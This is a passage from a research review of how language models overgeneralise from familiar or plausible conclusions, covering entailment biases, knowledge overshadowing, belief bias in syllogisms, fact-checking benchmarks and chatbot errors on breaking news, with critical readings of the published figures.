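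The researchers also asked each model whether the conclusion on its own was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they called the conclusion attested, meaning that it had probably appeared in the model's training data. A model that relied only on the premise would make errors at the same rate whether or not the conclusion was attested. But with random premises, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer wrongly that the premise entailed the conclusion when the conclusion was attested. GPT-3.5 made this error for 41% of attested conclusions and 19% of the others. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these figures only to 39% and 18%.

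LLaMA and PaLM had gone through pretraining only, so McKenna and colleagues trace the bias to pretraining rather than to later fine-tuning.

When the researchers read the random pairs, they found that 9.6% of the premises did entail the conclusion, and they couldn't decide about another 3.8%. These pairs inflate the error rates. They may also inflate the ratios, because a very general conclusion is more likely both to be familiar and to follow from a random premise. In an extreme case, where half of the conclusions were attested and all the accidental entailments fell among them, about 19 points of GPT-3.5's 41% could be correct answers, which would remove most of the gap. But such an uneven split is unlikely, and the bias also appeared with the original premises.

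Researchers separated the sentence pairs where a model's bias toward familiar conclusions helps from those where it hurts. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model can get this right just by knowing that Google owns YouTube. In the reverse pair, the conclusion that Google bought YouTube is also true, but it doesn't follow, because a company can come to own another without buying it. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on the pairs where the bias favored the right answer and 11 on the rest. LLaMA's score fell from 66 to 8 and PaLM's from 79 to 32.

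### Familiar names

In another experiment, McKenna and colleagues changed the names in the sentences but kept the logic the same. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any place and any food. The table gives the percentage of true entailments that each model recognised.

| Names used | Example of a premise | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
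| Original | India exports tons of rice | 68% | 92% | 76% |
| Types only | Location X exports tons of food Y | 67% | 76% | 51% |
| Random, rare in news | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 64% | 67% | 59% |
| Random, common in news | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 54% | 55% | 52% |

All three models did worse with common random names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to look up what they remember, and that having read a lot about something makes it harder for them to draw new inferences about it. One possible reason is that a model has many stored facts about Helsinki but none about its apple exports, and that absence counts against the conclusion even when the premise supports it. So relying on memory can lead a model to reject conclusions the text establishes, as well as to accept ones it doesn't.

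### Common words

The second bias concerns how common the wording is. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the reverse. A model could judge both directions correctly with the crude rule of affirming entailment whenever the conclusion uses a more common phrase than the premise. To test whether models use this rule, the researchers took phrase frequencies from Google's counts of words in books. They again used random premises and replaced the names with types, so that the models could hardly draw on memories of particular facts.

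LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly say that a premise entailed a hypothesis when the premise had the rarer wording of the two. The effect was only moderate when the sentences contained real names. The models may pay more attention to wording when they have no memory to rely on.

The rule often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a more general one. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found that in pairs of verbs such as "whisper" and "talk", the more general verb was about three times as common on average. But the rule isn't based on what words mean. "Police interrogated him" doesn't entail "Police arrested him", yet the rule favours the inference because "arrested" is the more common word.

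Cheng and colleagues found the same bias in four newer open models, including two versions of Llama 3 and a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models scored 8 to 14 points lower on pairs that went against the bias than on pairs it helped with. Fine-tuning on examples of entailment widened the gap to between 16 and 25 points, mainly because the models improved on the pairs the bias helped with. For example, Mistral 7B rose from 65 to 84 on those pairs, but only from 57 to 59 on the others.

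The fine-tuning examples were counterfactual, so remembering facts wouldn't help a model answer them. Cheng, Li and colleagues had earlier designed this kind of training data to reduce attestation bias, in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (2025). It seems that training a model to avoid one shortcut can strengthen another.

### When "most likely true" counts as entailment

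Some of these mistakes may come from the definition of entailment. RTE-1, an influential test of entailment from 2005, counted a conclusion as entailed if a person reading the text would typically infer that it was "most likely true", even if the text didn't guarantee it. By that definition, an accident on the highway entails worse traffic than usual. Kamath and colleagues treated that conclusion as likely but not entailed.

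The looser definition makes sense because little in ordinary language follows strictly. If a text reports that police led two men out of a house in handcuffs, a reader can reasonably infer that police arrested them, even though officers sometimes handcuff people without arresting them. Here the text provides specific evidence for the conclusion, but the definition doesn't require it to. Suppose the text reports only that Chicago's police chief gave a press conference on Monday, and the conclusion is that Chicago police arrested somebody last week. The conclusion is almost certainly true, but it was just as likely before anyone read the text. An annotator who marks this pair as entailment rewards the model for using a base rate.

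A likelihood ratio separates the two cases. The handcuffs are far more likely if police arrested the men than if they didn't, while the press conference is about equally likely either way. Labels based on "most likely true" don't record this difference, so a model trained on them could learn to affirm whatever is probable. (Fact-checking datasets can reward another shortcut, where the claim's wording alone gives away the verdict.)

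The objection is weaker against the main experiments by McKenna and colleagues, which didn't use RTE-1. Their prompts also included four worked examples that set a strict standard. In one, the premise was that Google owns YouTube, the conclusion was that Google bought it, and the correct answer was "neutral", because owning doesn't imply buying. Google did buy YouTube, so the example showed the models that a conclusion can be true without following from the premise.

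The researchers used RTE-1 only to see how much the biases affected scores on a well-known test. GPT-3.5 scored 85 where attestation pointed to the official answer and 48 where it didn't, but PaLM scored 87 and 83. These scores alone don't show how many of the official answers depended on plausibility.

### Seen before or merely likely

A conclusion can be plausible without being attested. "Police in this town arrested a trafficker last week" is plausible, but it can't be attested if the model's training ended a year ago. The doubled error rate is for attested conclusions, so we can't assume that conclusions that are merely plausible have the same effect.

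But the experiment didn't cleanly separate remembered conclusions from plausible ones. The researchers asked the models whether each conclusion was true instead of searching the training text for it. A model might answer "true" because it remembers the fact or because the statement sounds right, and Saynova and colleagues found that many correct answers could come from surface cues. So some of the conclusions counted as "attested" were probably just plausible.

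When types such as "location X" replaced the names, GPT-3.5 called only two conclusions true, which suggests that the names mattered a lot. But nobody could call "location X exports food Y" true without knowing the location and the food, so this result doesn't show that plausibility had no effect.

The bias towards common words is closer to plausibility because it doesn't require the model to remember the conclusion. But a common word can describe a rare event. "Arrested" is a common word even in a town where police haven't arrested anyone for years.

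*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes attestation bias, in which a model uses a conclusion's truth outside the context as a proxy for whether the premise entails it. A model could use plausibility in the same way. Given an article about rising national arrests, it would judge that an arrest in a particular town was likely and answer that the article supported it. An experiment could test this by comparing models' answers about common and rare events involving invented people, whom no model has read about.

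### Overshadowed conditions

A model can also ignore part of the question. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. "Famous" and "North Korea" are so strongly associated with Kim that "singer" has too little effect on the answer. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing.

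They describe it with two sets of training statements that share most of their words. The larger set has *m* statements, in which the shared words appear with a detail *a* and lead to the answer Yₐ. The smaller set has *n* statements, in which the same words appear with a detail *b* and lead to another answer. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt contains *b* but the model still answers Yₐ. Zhang and colleagues measure it as

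R = P(Yₐ | shared words and *b*) / P(Yₐ | shared words and *a*)

The numerator is how often the model gives the common answer when that answer is wrong, and the denominator is how often it gives the common answer when that answer is right. R is 0 if the model never makes this mistake, and 1 if it gives the common answer equally often for both details.

The researchers found that R rises with the logarithm of three quantities:

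- **Popularity (P):** *m*/*n*, or how many times more common the larger set is.
- **Length (L):** the length of the shared words and the detail together, divided by the length of the detail. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", "singer" is one word out of seven, so L is 7.
- **Model size (S):** the number of parameters.

For popularity, the law is

R = α log(P/P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. The formulas for length and size have the same form, and each describes what happens when the other two quantities stay fixed. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, because R can't keep rising once the model gives the common answer every time.

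Zhang and colleagues trained models on meaningless token sequences to control these quantities exactly. They varied popularity from 2:1 to 100:1 and used models ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models made more of these errors, which is surprising because they usually answer more factual questions correctly. The researchers suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and lose rare distinctions in the process.

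They then fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary English and used the fitted law to predict the error rates. The predictions had an average relative error of 8%. In one task, the training data placed five events in Dubai for every one in Istanbul, and models tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event was. This resembles the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues described, except that here the training data included the right answer.

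There is less evidence from models that people use. In a version of Schrödinger's puzzle where the cat starts dead, GPT-4o correctly gave it a 0% chance of being alive when the box was opened. When a longer description mentioned the dead cat among other contents, the model answered 50%, which is the answer to the familiar puzzle where the cat starts alive. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the length of the description. These are single answers, so they can't establish an error rate.

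Overshadowing may contribute to the trafficking error. The town's name and the date are a small part of a claim that otherwise resembles thousands of reports of real arrests. But the experiments concern cases where a common fact overrides a rare one the model has read, so they don't directly cover a model that has read nothing about the town that week.

### Giving more weight to the neglected word

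Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how the software picks tokens and needs no further training. It hides words in the prompt one at a time and compares the model's probabilities with and without each word. If hiding a word makes too little difference, the method treats that word as overshadowed. It then scores each likely answer by

log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without the word)

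Suppose a model is asked about a North Korean singer and gives Kim a probability of 30% and a real singer 10%. Ordinary decoding picks Kim. With the word "singer" hidden, the probabilities are 60% and 1%. Under the new score, Kim gets ln(0.3/0.6) ≈ −0.7 and the singer gets ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 2.3, so the method picks the singer.

The researchers tested CoDA on two small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In NQ-Swap, the model reads a document that has another name in place of the true answer to a question, and must answer with the name in the document. In MemoTrap's proverb task, it must end a well-known proverb with an unusual word, such as "thoughts" after "Actions speak louder than". The table gives the percentage of correct answers with ordinary decoding and with CoDA.

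| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| MemoTrap proverbs | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| Meaningless sequences | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |

The largest gains the paper reports are 18.3 percentage points on NQ-Swap, 13.1 on MemoTrap and 27.9 on the researchers' own data. NQ-Swap is the test closest to the staff handbook problem, and both models still got more than 70% of it wrong. Asking them to reason step by step raised their NQ-Swap scores to about 19%.

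CoDA also slightly lowered Llama's scores on two general tests, from 75.6% to 73.8% on HellaSwag and from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU. It needs access to the model's token probabilities and must rerun the model for each word it hides. It also depends on the right answer being among the model's likely ones. If the correct response is that nobody knows, but the model gives that response almost no probability, CoDA won't produce it.

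### Invalid arguments with believable conclusions

Psychologists have studied a similar error in people since long before language models existed. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
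- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

The argument about roses is invalid, because plenty of things that need water aren't flowers, but its conclusion is true. The argument about whales is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but one premise is false. Someone with belief bias tends to accept the argument about roses and reject the one about whales.

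*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models on three kinds of problem. On simple inferences, both were accurate and believability mattered little. Both were less accurate on syllogisms like those above. Believability mattered a great deal on the Wason selection task, a harder puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. This suggests that models, like people, rely more on what they believe when the logic is difficult.

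Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside the model. They averaged a model's internal values when it judged arguments valid and subtracted the average for arguments it judged invalid. The difference is a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using the model's judgments of whether single statements were true.

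The validity and plausibility directions were similar, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction was much less similar to a direction for whether one term is more general than another, at 0.10 to 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's internal values could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid". Models with more similar validity and plausibility directions also tended to have a stronger belief bias. So models seem to represent "this follows" and "this is true" in overlapping ways, which could also explain why they judge that attested conclusions follow from random premises.

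### Reasoning models

Writing out intermediate steps removes most of this bias on syllogisms. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, and Qwen3-14B, a model trained to reason at length. The table shows the percentage of arguments each model judged correctly when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100 → 99 | 97 → 95 |
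| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 61 → 93 | 61 → 93 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 68 → 87 | 91 → 99 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98 → 100 | 97 → 100 |

The bias is the difference between results for believable and unbelievable conclusions, calculated separately for valid and invalid arguments and then averaged. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it from 35 points to 10 for Qwen2.5 and from 21 to under 2 for Qwen3. Qwen2.5 still accepted 13% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which are the closest match to an overgeneralised inference.

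Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured how much less accurate each model was when logic and belief conflicted than when the two agreed. The average gap was 10.8 points, but it was under 2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6. Qwen3-Next Thinking had a gap of 28 points even though it is a reasoning model.

That last figure is probably misleading. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agreed were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 where they conflicted. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore show a gap of 52 points, even if belief had no effect on its answers. Qwen3-Next Thinking accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. That pattern alone would produce a gap of about 30 points, so the result gives no real evidence of belief bias in that model.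 The small gaps for the best models are more reliable, because those models got nearly everything right.

Researchers still treat the bias as an open problem, and SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, devoted a 2026 task to it. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect). The content effect measures how much plausibility changes accuracy, so a larger effect lowered the score. A system by Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the basic task without relying on a model to judge validity. It converted each argument into its logical form, partly with a language model, and looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. There is no such table for deciding whether a news article supports a claim about an arrest.

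The results on syllogisms may not extend to everyday questions. These tests instruct the model to judge only whether the conclusion follows, while a user who asks whether police arrested somebody usually wants to know what happened. A model may be able to separate these two questions when asked to and still answer the user based on what is plausible. The tests also leave out the leading models of late 2026, and most of the evidence on attestation bias comes from much older models.

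Newer models can also be slow to give up a conclusion they have already drawn. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, general rules with exceptions and then revealed further facts one at a time. The rules were like "birds usually fly", but used invented words so that no conclusion was familiar. Nearly all the models were more accurate when a new fact supported their current answer than when it overturned it. Several correctly identified that a fact weakened the conclusion but still kept the conclusion. If the same happens with real events, a model that has inferred an arrest because arrests are common may repeat the claim even after reading that the police deny it.

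## How often does this happen when models check claims?

In claim checking, overgeneralised inference should appear as a firm verdict on a claim that the evidence doesn't settle. Benchmarks can count such verdicts, but few record why the model gave them. The model may have relied on what is common, remembered the fact, misread a passage or responded to a cue in the wording.

### Two benchmarks and their labels

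FEVER (2018) has more than 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia and checked against it. A system must label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last label is relative to Wikipedia. It means that annotators found nothing to settle the claim, even though they could look beyond the first pages on their screens. A later version, FEVER 2.0, adds claims that people wrote to trick the systems.

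AVeriTeC uses real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated, and adds a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators built the latest test set. One annotator wrote questions about the claim, answered them from the fact-check and other sources, and gave a verdict. Another gave a verdict after seeing only the claim, the questions and the answers. If the verdicts differed, other annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers dropped the claim if those verdicts differed too. So "not enough evidence" means two people independently thought the answers left the claim open. The procedure also removes claims where people disagree about how much evidence is enough, and plausibility may matter most for those.

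The label is correct for only 42 of the 1,000 claims in the 2025 test set, so a system that never used it would lose at most 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. A system that always answered "refuted" would get 71.9% of the verdicts right. The label's share is 6% in a successor task for claims with images, described in Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*.

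Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on "not enough evidence" or on conflicting evidence. The scoring may explain part of this, because the competition credits a verdict only if the system also retrieved evidence similar to the annotators'. The overall scores can't show a trend, because between 2024 and 2025 the organisers changed how they compared evidence and began to require systems that could run on a single graphics card in about a minute per claim. The winner scored 63% in 2024, according to Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, and 33% in 2025.

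### Verdicts that don't depend on the evidence

In 2019 Tal Schuster and colleagues trained classifiers on FEVER's claims without showing them any evidence. The classifiers did nearly as well as leading systems that read the evidence. They could judge claims from the wording alone because people who write false claims tend to use phrases such as "did not". *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) still lists this reliance on wording as a weakness of models trained on FEVER.

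Schuster and colleagues then built a corrected test set in which each claim appears twice, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. For example, a claim that a film came out in 1998 might appear once with a passage giving that year and once with a passage giving 2001. A classifier that reads only the claim must give the same verdict both times, so it is right exactly half the time. Systems trained on FEVER did much worse on this set. The drop could have come from reliance on wording rather than plausibility, since a classifier can reject every sentence containing "did not" without using any information about what usually happens.

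Newer models also keep their verdicts when the evidence is removed. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave models a claim and a document and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. Every claim was originally labelled supported or refuted, but once the evidence was gone, the right answer was "not enough information". The table shows how much of each model's original accuracy on FEVER remained, so lower figures in the last two columns are better.

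| Model | Accuracy with the full document | Share left after one deletion | Share left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on FEVER | 96% | 89% | 89% |

Remaining evidence may partly explain the figures after one deletion, because a document often contains several sentences that settle a claim. That explanation is weaker after four deletions, when the fine-tuned model still matched the official verdict on about 86% of the claims even though every sentence it had cited had been deleted. Its training data left out claims labelled "not enough information", so it was never trained to give that answer.

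Deng and colleagues attribute this to stored knowledge. Cues in the wording could also contribute, but they probably don't explain everything, since after four deletions the fine-tuned model kept 85% of its accuracy on a set of scientific claims it hadn't trained on. But the test can't distinguish a model that uses stored knowledge from one that accepts claims because they sound likely.

### When the evidence is on the subject but settles nothing

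Pavlíček and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, on 65 claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0 whose official label was "not enough information". The model got 49 right when it could search only small collections of about 50 passages, but only 14 when it could search all of Wikipedia, about 20 million passages. In 48 of the 51 errors with Wikipedia, the model judged the claim "supported" or "refuted". The other three were technical failures.

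The results from the small collections suggest why. For 39 of the claims, the collections contained nothing on the subject, and the model got only one wrong. For the other 26, they contained sentences that annotators had chosen for a related claim, and the model got 15 wrong. The model could recognise when relevant text was missing, but it often decided a claim when the text was on the right subject and didn't settle the matter.

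The researchers didn't check whether the extra verdicts were justified, and the full Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators missed. But the result was similar on 238 new claims with the same label. The model got 67 right, or 90 when it could choose its own searches.

In a companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) replaced the evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims with passages written for other, similarly worded claims. The 9-billion-parameter model still reached a verdict on 43 of the claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 21. Most of these verdicts were "refuted". But 63% of the smaller model's verdicts and 81% of the larger one's matched the official ones, while answering "refuted" every time would have matched only 35%. The models must have used some real information,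 from memory or from the passages, so these verdicts can't all be counted as errors.

Some of the verdicts had nothing to do with plausibility. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both models rightly gave no verdict. But in a more elaborate procedure, copies of the smaller model proposed quotations and another copy audited them, and this procedure marked the claim as refuted on the grounds that it came from a prank website.

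The larger model's caution was costly when the proper evidence was there. It got 156 of the 300 claims right and the smaller model 186, mainly because it answered "not enough information" far more often. In the first study, ten models read identical evidence for 215 claims that were officially supported or refuted, and between 17 and 82 of these ended as "not enough information". (Automatic rules that overrode the model's verdict caused about a fifth of these cases.)

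Some of this caution is defensible. Wikipedia calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film, and the annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film. The 9-billion-parameter model answered that the passage did not settle the question. That answer is reasonable because a film can be both, as *Alien* is, and the annotators' label relies on what most science-fiction films are like. Labels like this one lower a model's score when it avoids overgeneralising.

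In another case, the larger model was too cautious. The claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque received eight months in jail. The evidence described two people who did this and received that sentence, but didn't name them. The smaller model accepted the claim, while the larger one didn't because the names were missing. The smaller model's inference was reasonable because so few pairs have done this that the passage is almost certainly about the same two men. The same inference would not have been justified for a common crime such as shoplifting.

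Other systems fail on "not enough evidence" claims because of their design. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested a classifier that judges whether a sentence entails or contradicts a claim. It labelled 978 of 1,025 such claims as supported or contradicted. The software that combined its scores compared only entailment with contradiction, so it marked one claim as supported even though 97% of the weight was on "neutral". The classifier was right on 27% of all claims in the dataset, compared with 79 to 84% for language models. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes another error, in which a model without explicit instructions treats evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it.

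### Checking invented news

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested claims about recent events, which are closer to the trafficking example. They had GPT-4o and GLM-4 write 92 news stories from prompts that contained errors. Some events were impossible, such as the late basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers. Some were very unlikely, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, and others were real events with the wrong date, place or people.

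The researchers divided the stories by hand into 1,337 claims and looked each one up. They then asked both models whether the stories and the claims were accurate. GPT-4o accepted nine of its own 47 stories as accurate, although all of them contained errors.

On separate claims, the models often gave no verdict. Without search, GPT-4o gave none on 315 of the 697 claims from its own stories (45%), and GLM-4 gave none on 400 (57%). GLM-4 was wrong on only 12. Saju and colleagues found a similar pattern with 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models they tested, but it gave no classification for 43% of the claims.

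Yao and colleagues then entered each of the 697 claims into Google and gave GPT-4o excerpts from up to five results. The table shows the number of claims with and without search.

| GPT-4o's verdict | False claims (532) | True claims (165) | All claims (697) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 201 → 371 | 143 → 111 | 344 → 482 |
| Right, with wrong reasoning | 5 → 10 | 0 → 1 | 5 → 11 |
| Wrong | 29 → 68 | 4 → 24 | 33 → 92 |
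| No verdict | 297 → 83 | 18 → 29 | 315 → 112 |

Search raised the share of right verdicts from 49% to 69%. Wrong verdicts also rose, from 4.7% to 13%, while non-answers fell from 45% to 16%. The 49% includes 38 verdicts for which GPT-4o gave no reasoning.

All of the improvement came from false claims. On true claims, GPT-4o gave fewer right verdicts, more wrong ones and more non-answers with search. Among the claims it decided, its error rate with search rose from about 3% to 18% on true claims and from 12% to 15% on false ones. With search, it was right on 67% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, although the paper concludes that models are better at verifying true claims than false ones.

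Google returned nothing for 114 of the claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Ten of these verdicts were wrong, about 9% of the 114 (the paper's table misprints this as 0.9%). The other 64 were right, but about three-quarters of all the claims were false, so a model that answered "false" whenever a search found nothing would usually be right. Yao and colleagues suggest that the empty results may have prompted GPT-4o to guess this way. With no search results, it rejected one quotation from the town manager of Watertown, Massachusetts, and named another official as the real speaker.

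The study's error rates for local news are easy to misread because they include non-answers. Without search, GPT-4o's error rate on its own stories was 80% for claims from local news and 39% for claims from national news. Of the 353 errors, 315 were non-answers, so at least 122 of the 160 local errors were non-answers. GPT-4o mostly gave no verdict on local claims. The contrast between events and lasting facts, such as the tennis player Aryna Sabalenka's nationality, is more reliable. GPT-4o was wrong on 30 of 509 claims about events and 3 of 188 about lasting facts.

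Yao and colleagues traced the 92 wrong verdicts with search to irrelevant results (55), faulty reasoning (27) and missing results (10). They didn't record which errors happened because a claim sounded plausible. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 68 false claims, or 13% of them, so at most that many were accepted because they described common events. The true number could be much lower. This count also leaves out any true claims that the model accepted for the same bad reason.

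The reasons varied widely in the published examples. One false claim quoted the tennis player Naomi Osaka after the 2024 Australian Open final, which she didn't play in. GPT-4o rejected it because the tournament is "typically held in January", so she couldn't have been talking about a recent win in July. This reasoning relies on what is typical, but the verdict was right. In another answer, GPT-4o first called it false that Sabalenka was the second seed, then explained why she was and concluded that the claim was accurate.

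These rates are a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026. GPT-4o is an old model, and the search was crude, using the claim itself as the query and supplying only excerpts.

### True claims that sound false

A model that judges by what is common is also likely to reject true claims about uncommon events. In January 2026, the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and *Wired* asked several chatbots about it within hours. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, quotes ChatGPT as answering, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that the search tool Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

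Marcus also quotes ChatGPT's explanation for the confusion, which included "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". These are general reasons to doubt startling reports rather than evidence about this one. But the model may just have had outdated information. Another denial, reproduced in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". A model with old information and no search might have denied an ordinary change of president just as firmly.

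Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots on current claims since February 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, but the charity doesn't say how many questions they asked, so we can't calculate an error rate.

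Only four of the 39 errors were clear denials of something real. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact published its article. Grok denied that the political party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, and later denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. None of these errors was obviously caused by the claim being unusual, and Grok's error about Mamdani may have come from old information. The small number is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because Full Fact mostly asks about claims it is about to debunk, so the chatbots had few chances to reject a true one.

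In most of the errors, chatbots instead accepted fake images as real or gave the wrong setting for real ones. Full Fact didn't classify the errors by cause, but some look like guesses from the news of the day. During Iran's missile attacks on Israel, Grok said that videos of fires in Glasgow and Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, but it added an Israeli news outlet, a date and a street, which goes beyond inferring the place from the news.

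OpenAI objected that the test didn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. A chatbot that couldn't open a link had little to go on except the question, so it would be more likely to guess from what seemed plausible. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

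### What the benchmarks leave untested

In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied the reasons behind verdicts by having GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning on about 30,400 pairs of documents and claims from nine datasets. They read 1,000 of these traces and identified six strategies. By far the most common was finding a passage that matched the claim. Combining information from several sentences was much less common overall, and checking a claim step by step was rare in every dataset.

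The datasets differed greatly in how often the model had to recognise that a document lacked the necessary information. It did this in fewer than 1% of the traces for AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, and in more than 70% for FactCheck-GPT, a set of claims from chatbot answers. A model could therefore score well on the news summaries even if it was poor at recognising missing evidence.

The analysis probably missed many overgeneralised inferences. Rao and Callison-Burch kept only the traces that reached the official verdict and discarded the other 21%, which would include any cases where a plausible claim had misled the model. The only verdicts were also "yes" and "no", and "no" covered both claims that the document contradicted and claims that it didn't mention. A model that rejected an unmentioned claim because it sounded strange would get the same score as one that rejected it because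 the document didn't mention it.

The researchers also trained a small model on the traces and sorted its errors. On general claims, its most common error was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document. On scientific claims, its most common error was being too cautious. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't give the number of genomes. The error categories include confident reasoning that the document doesn't support, but there is no category for reasoning from what is typical.

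To measure the effect of plausibility, researchers would need to change the claim while keeping the evidence the same. For example, they could give a model national figures for trafficking arrests and ask whether police made such an arrest last month, once for Chicago and once for a village of 300 people. If the model accepted the claim about Chicago more often, the figures couldn't explain the difference.

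## How often does this happen when models answer questions and summarise documents?

One benchmark for question answering keeps the evidence the same and changes only the people in it. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote 325 short scenarios, each based on a documented stereotype, and expanded them into 58,492 multiple-choice questions. (The letters stand for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering.)

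### Who was forgetful?

In one scenario, the new members of a book club meet its two organisers, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old. The model is asked "Who was forgetful?" and can choose either organiser or "unknown". Nothing in the story is about anyone's memory, so the right answer is "unknown". A longer version adds that the 78-year-old eagerly greeted everyone, while the 22-year-old held back because they couldn't remember some members' names.

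| Question | Right answer, short story | Right answer, longer story |
|---|---|---|
| "Who was forgetful?" | Unknown | The 22-year-old |
| "Who was not forgetful?" | Unknown | The 78-year-old |

Asking both questions distinguishes a model that associates old age with forgetfulness from one that names the older person in answer to either question. The researchers also swap the two people's roles and the order in which they appear.

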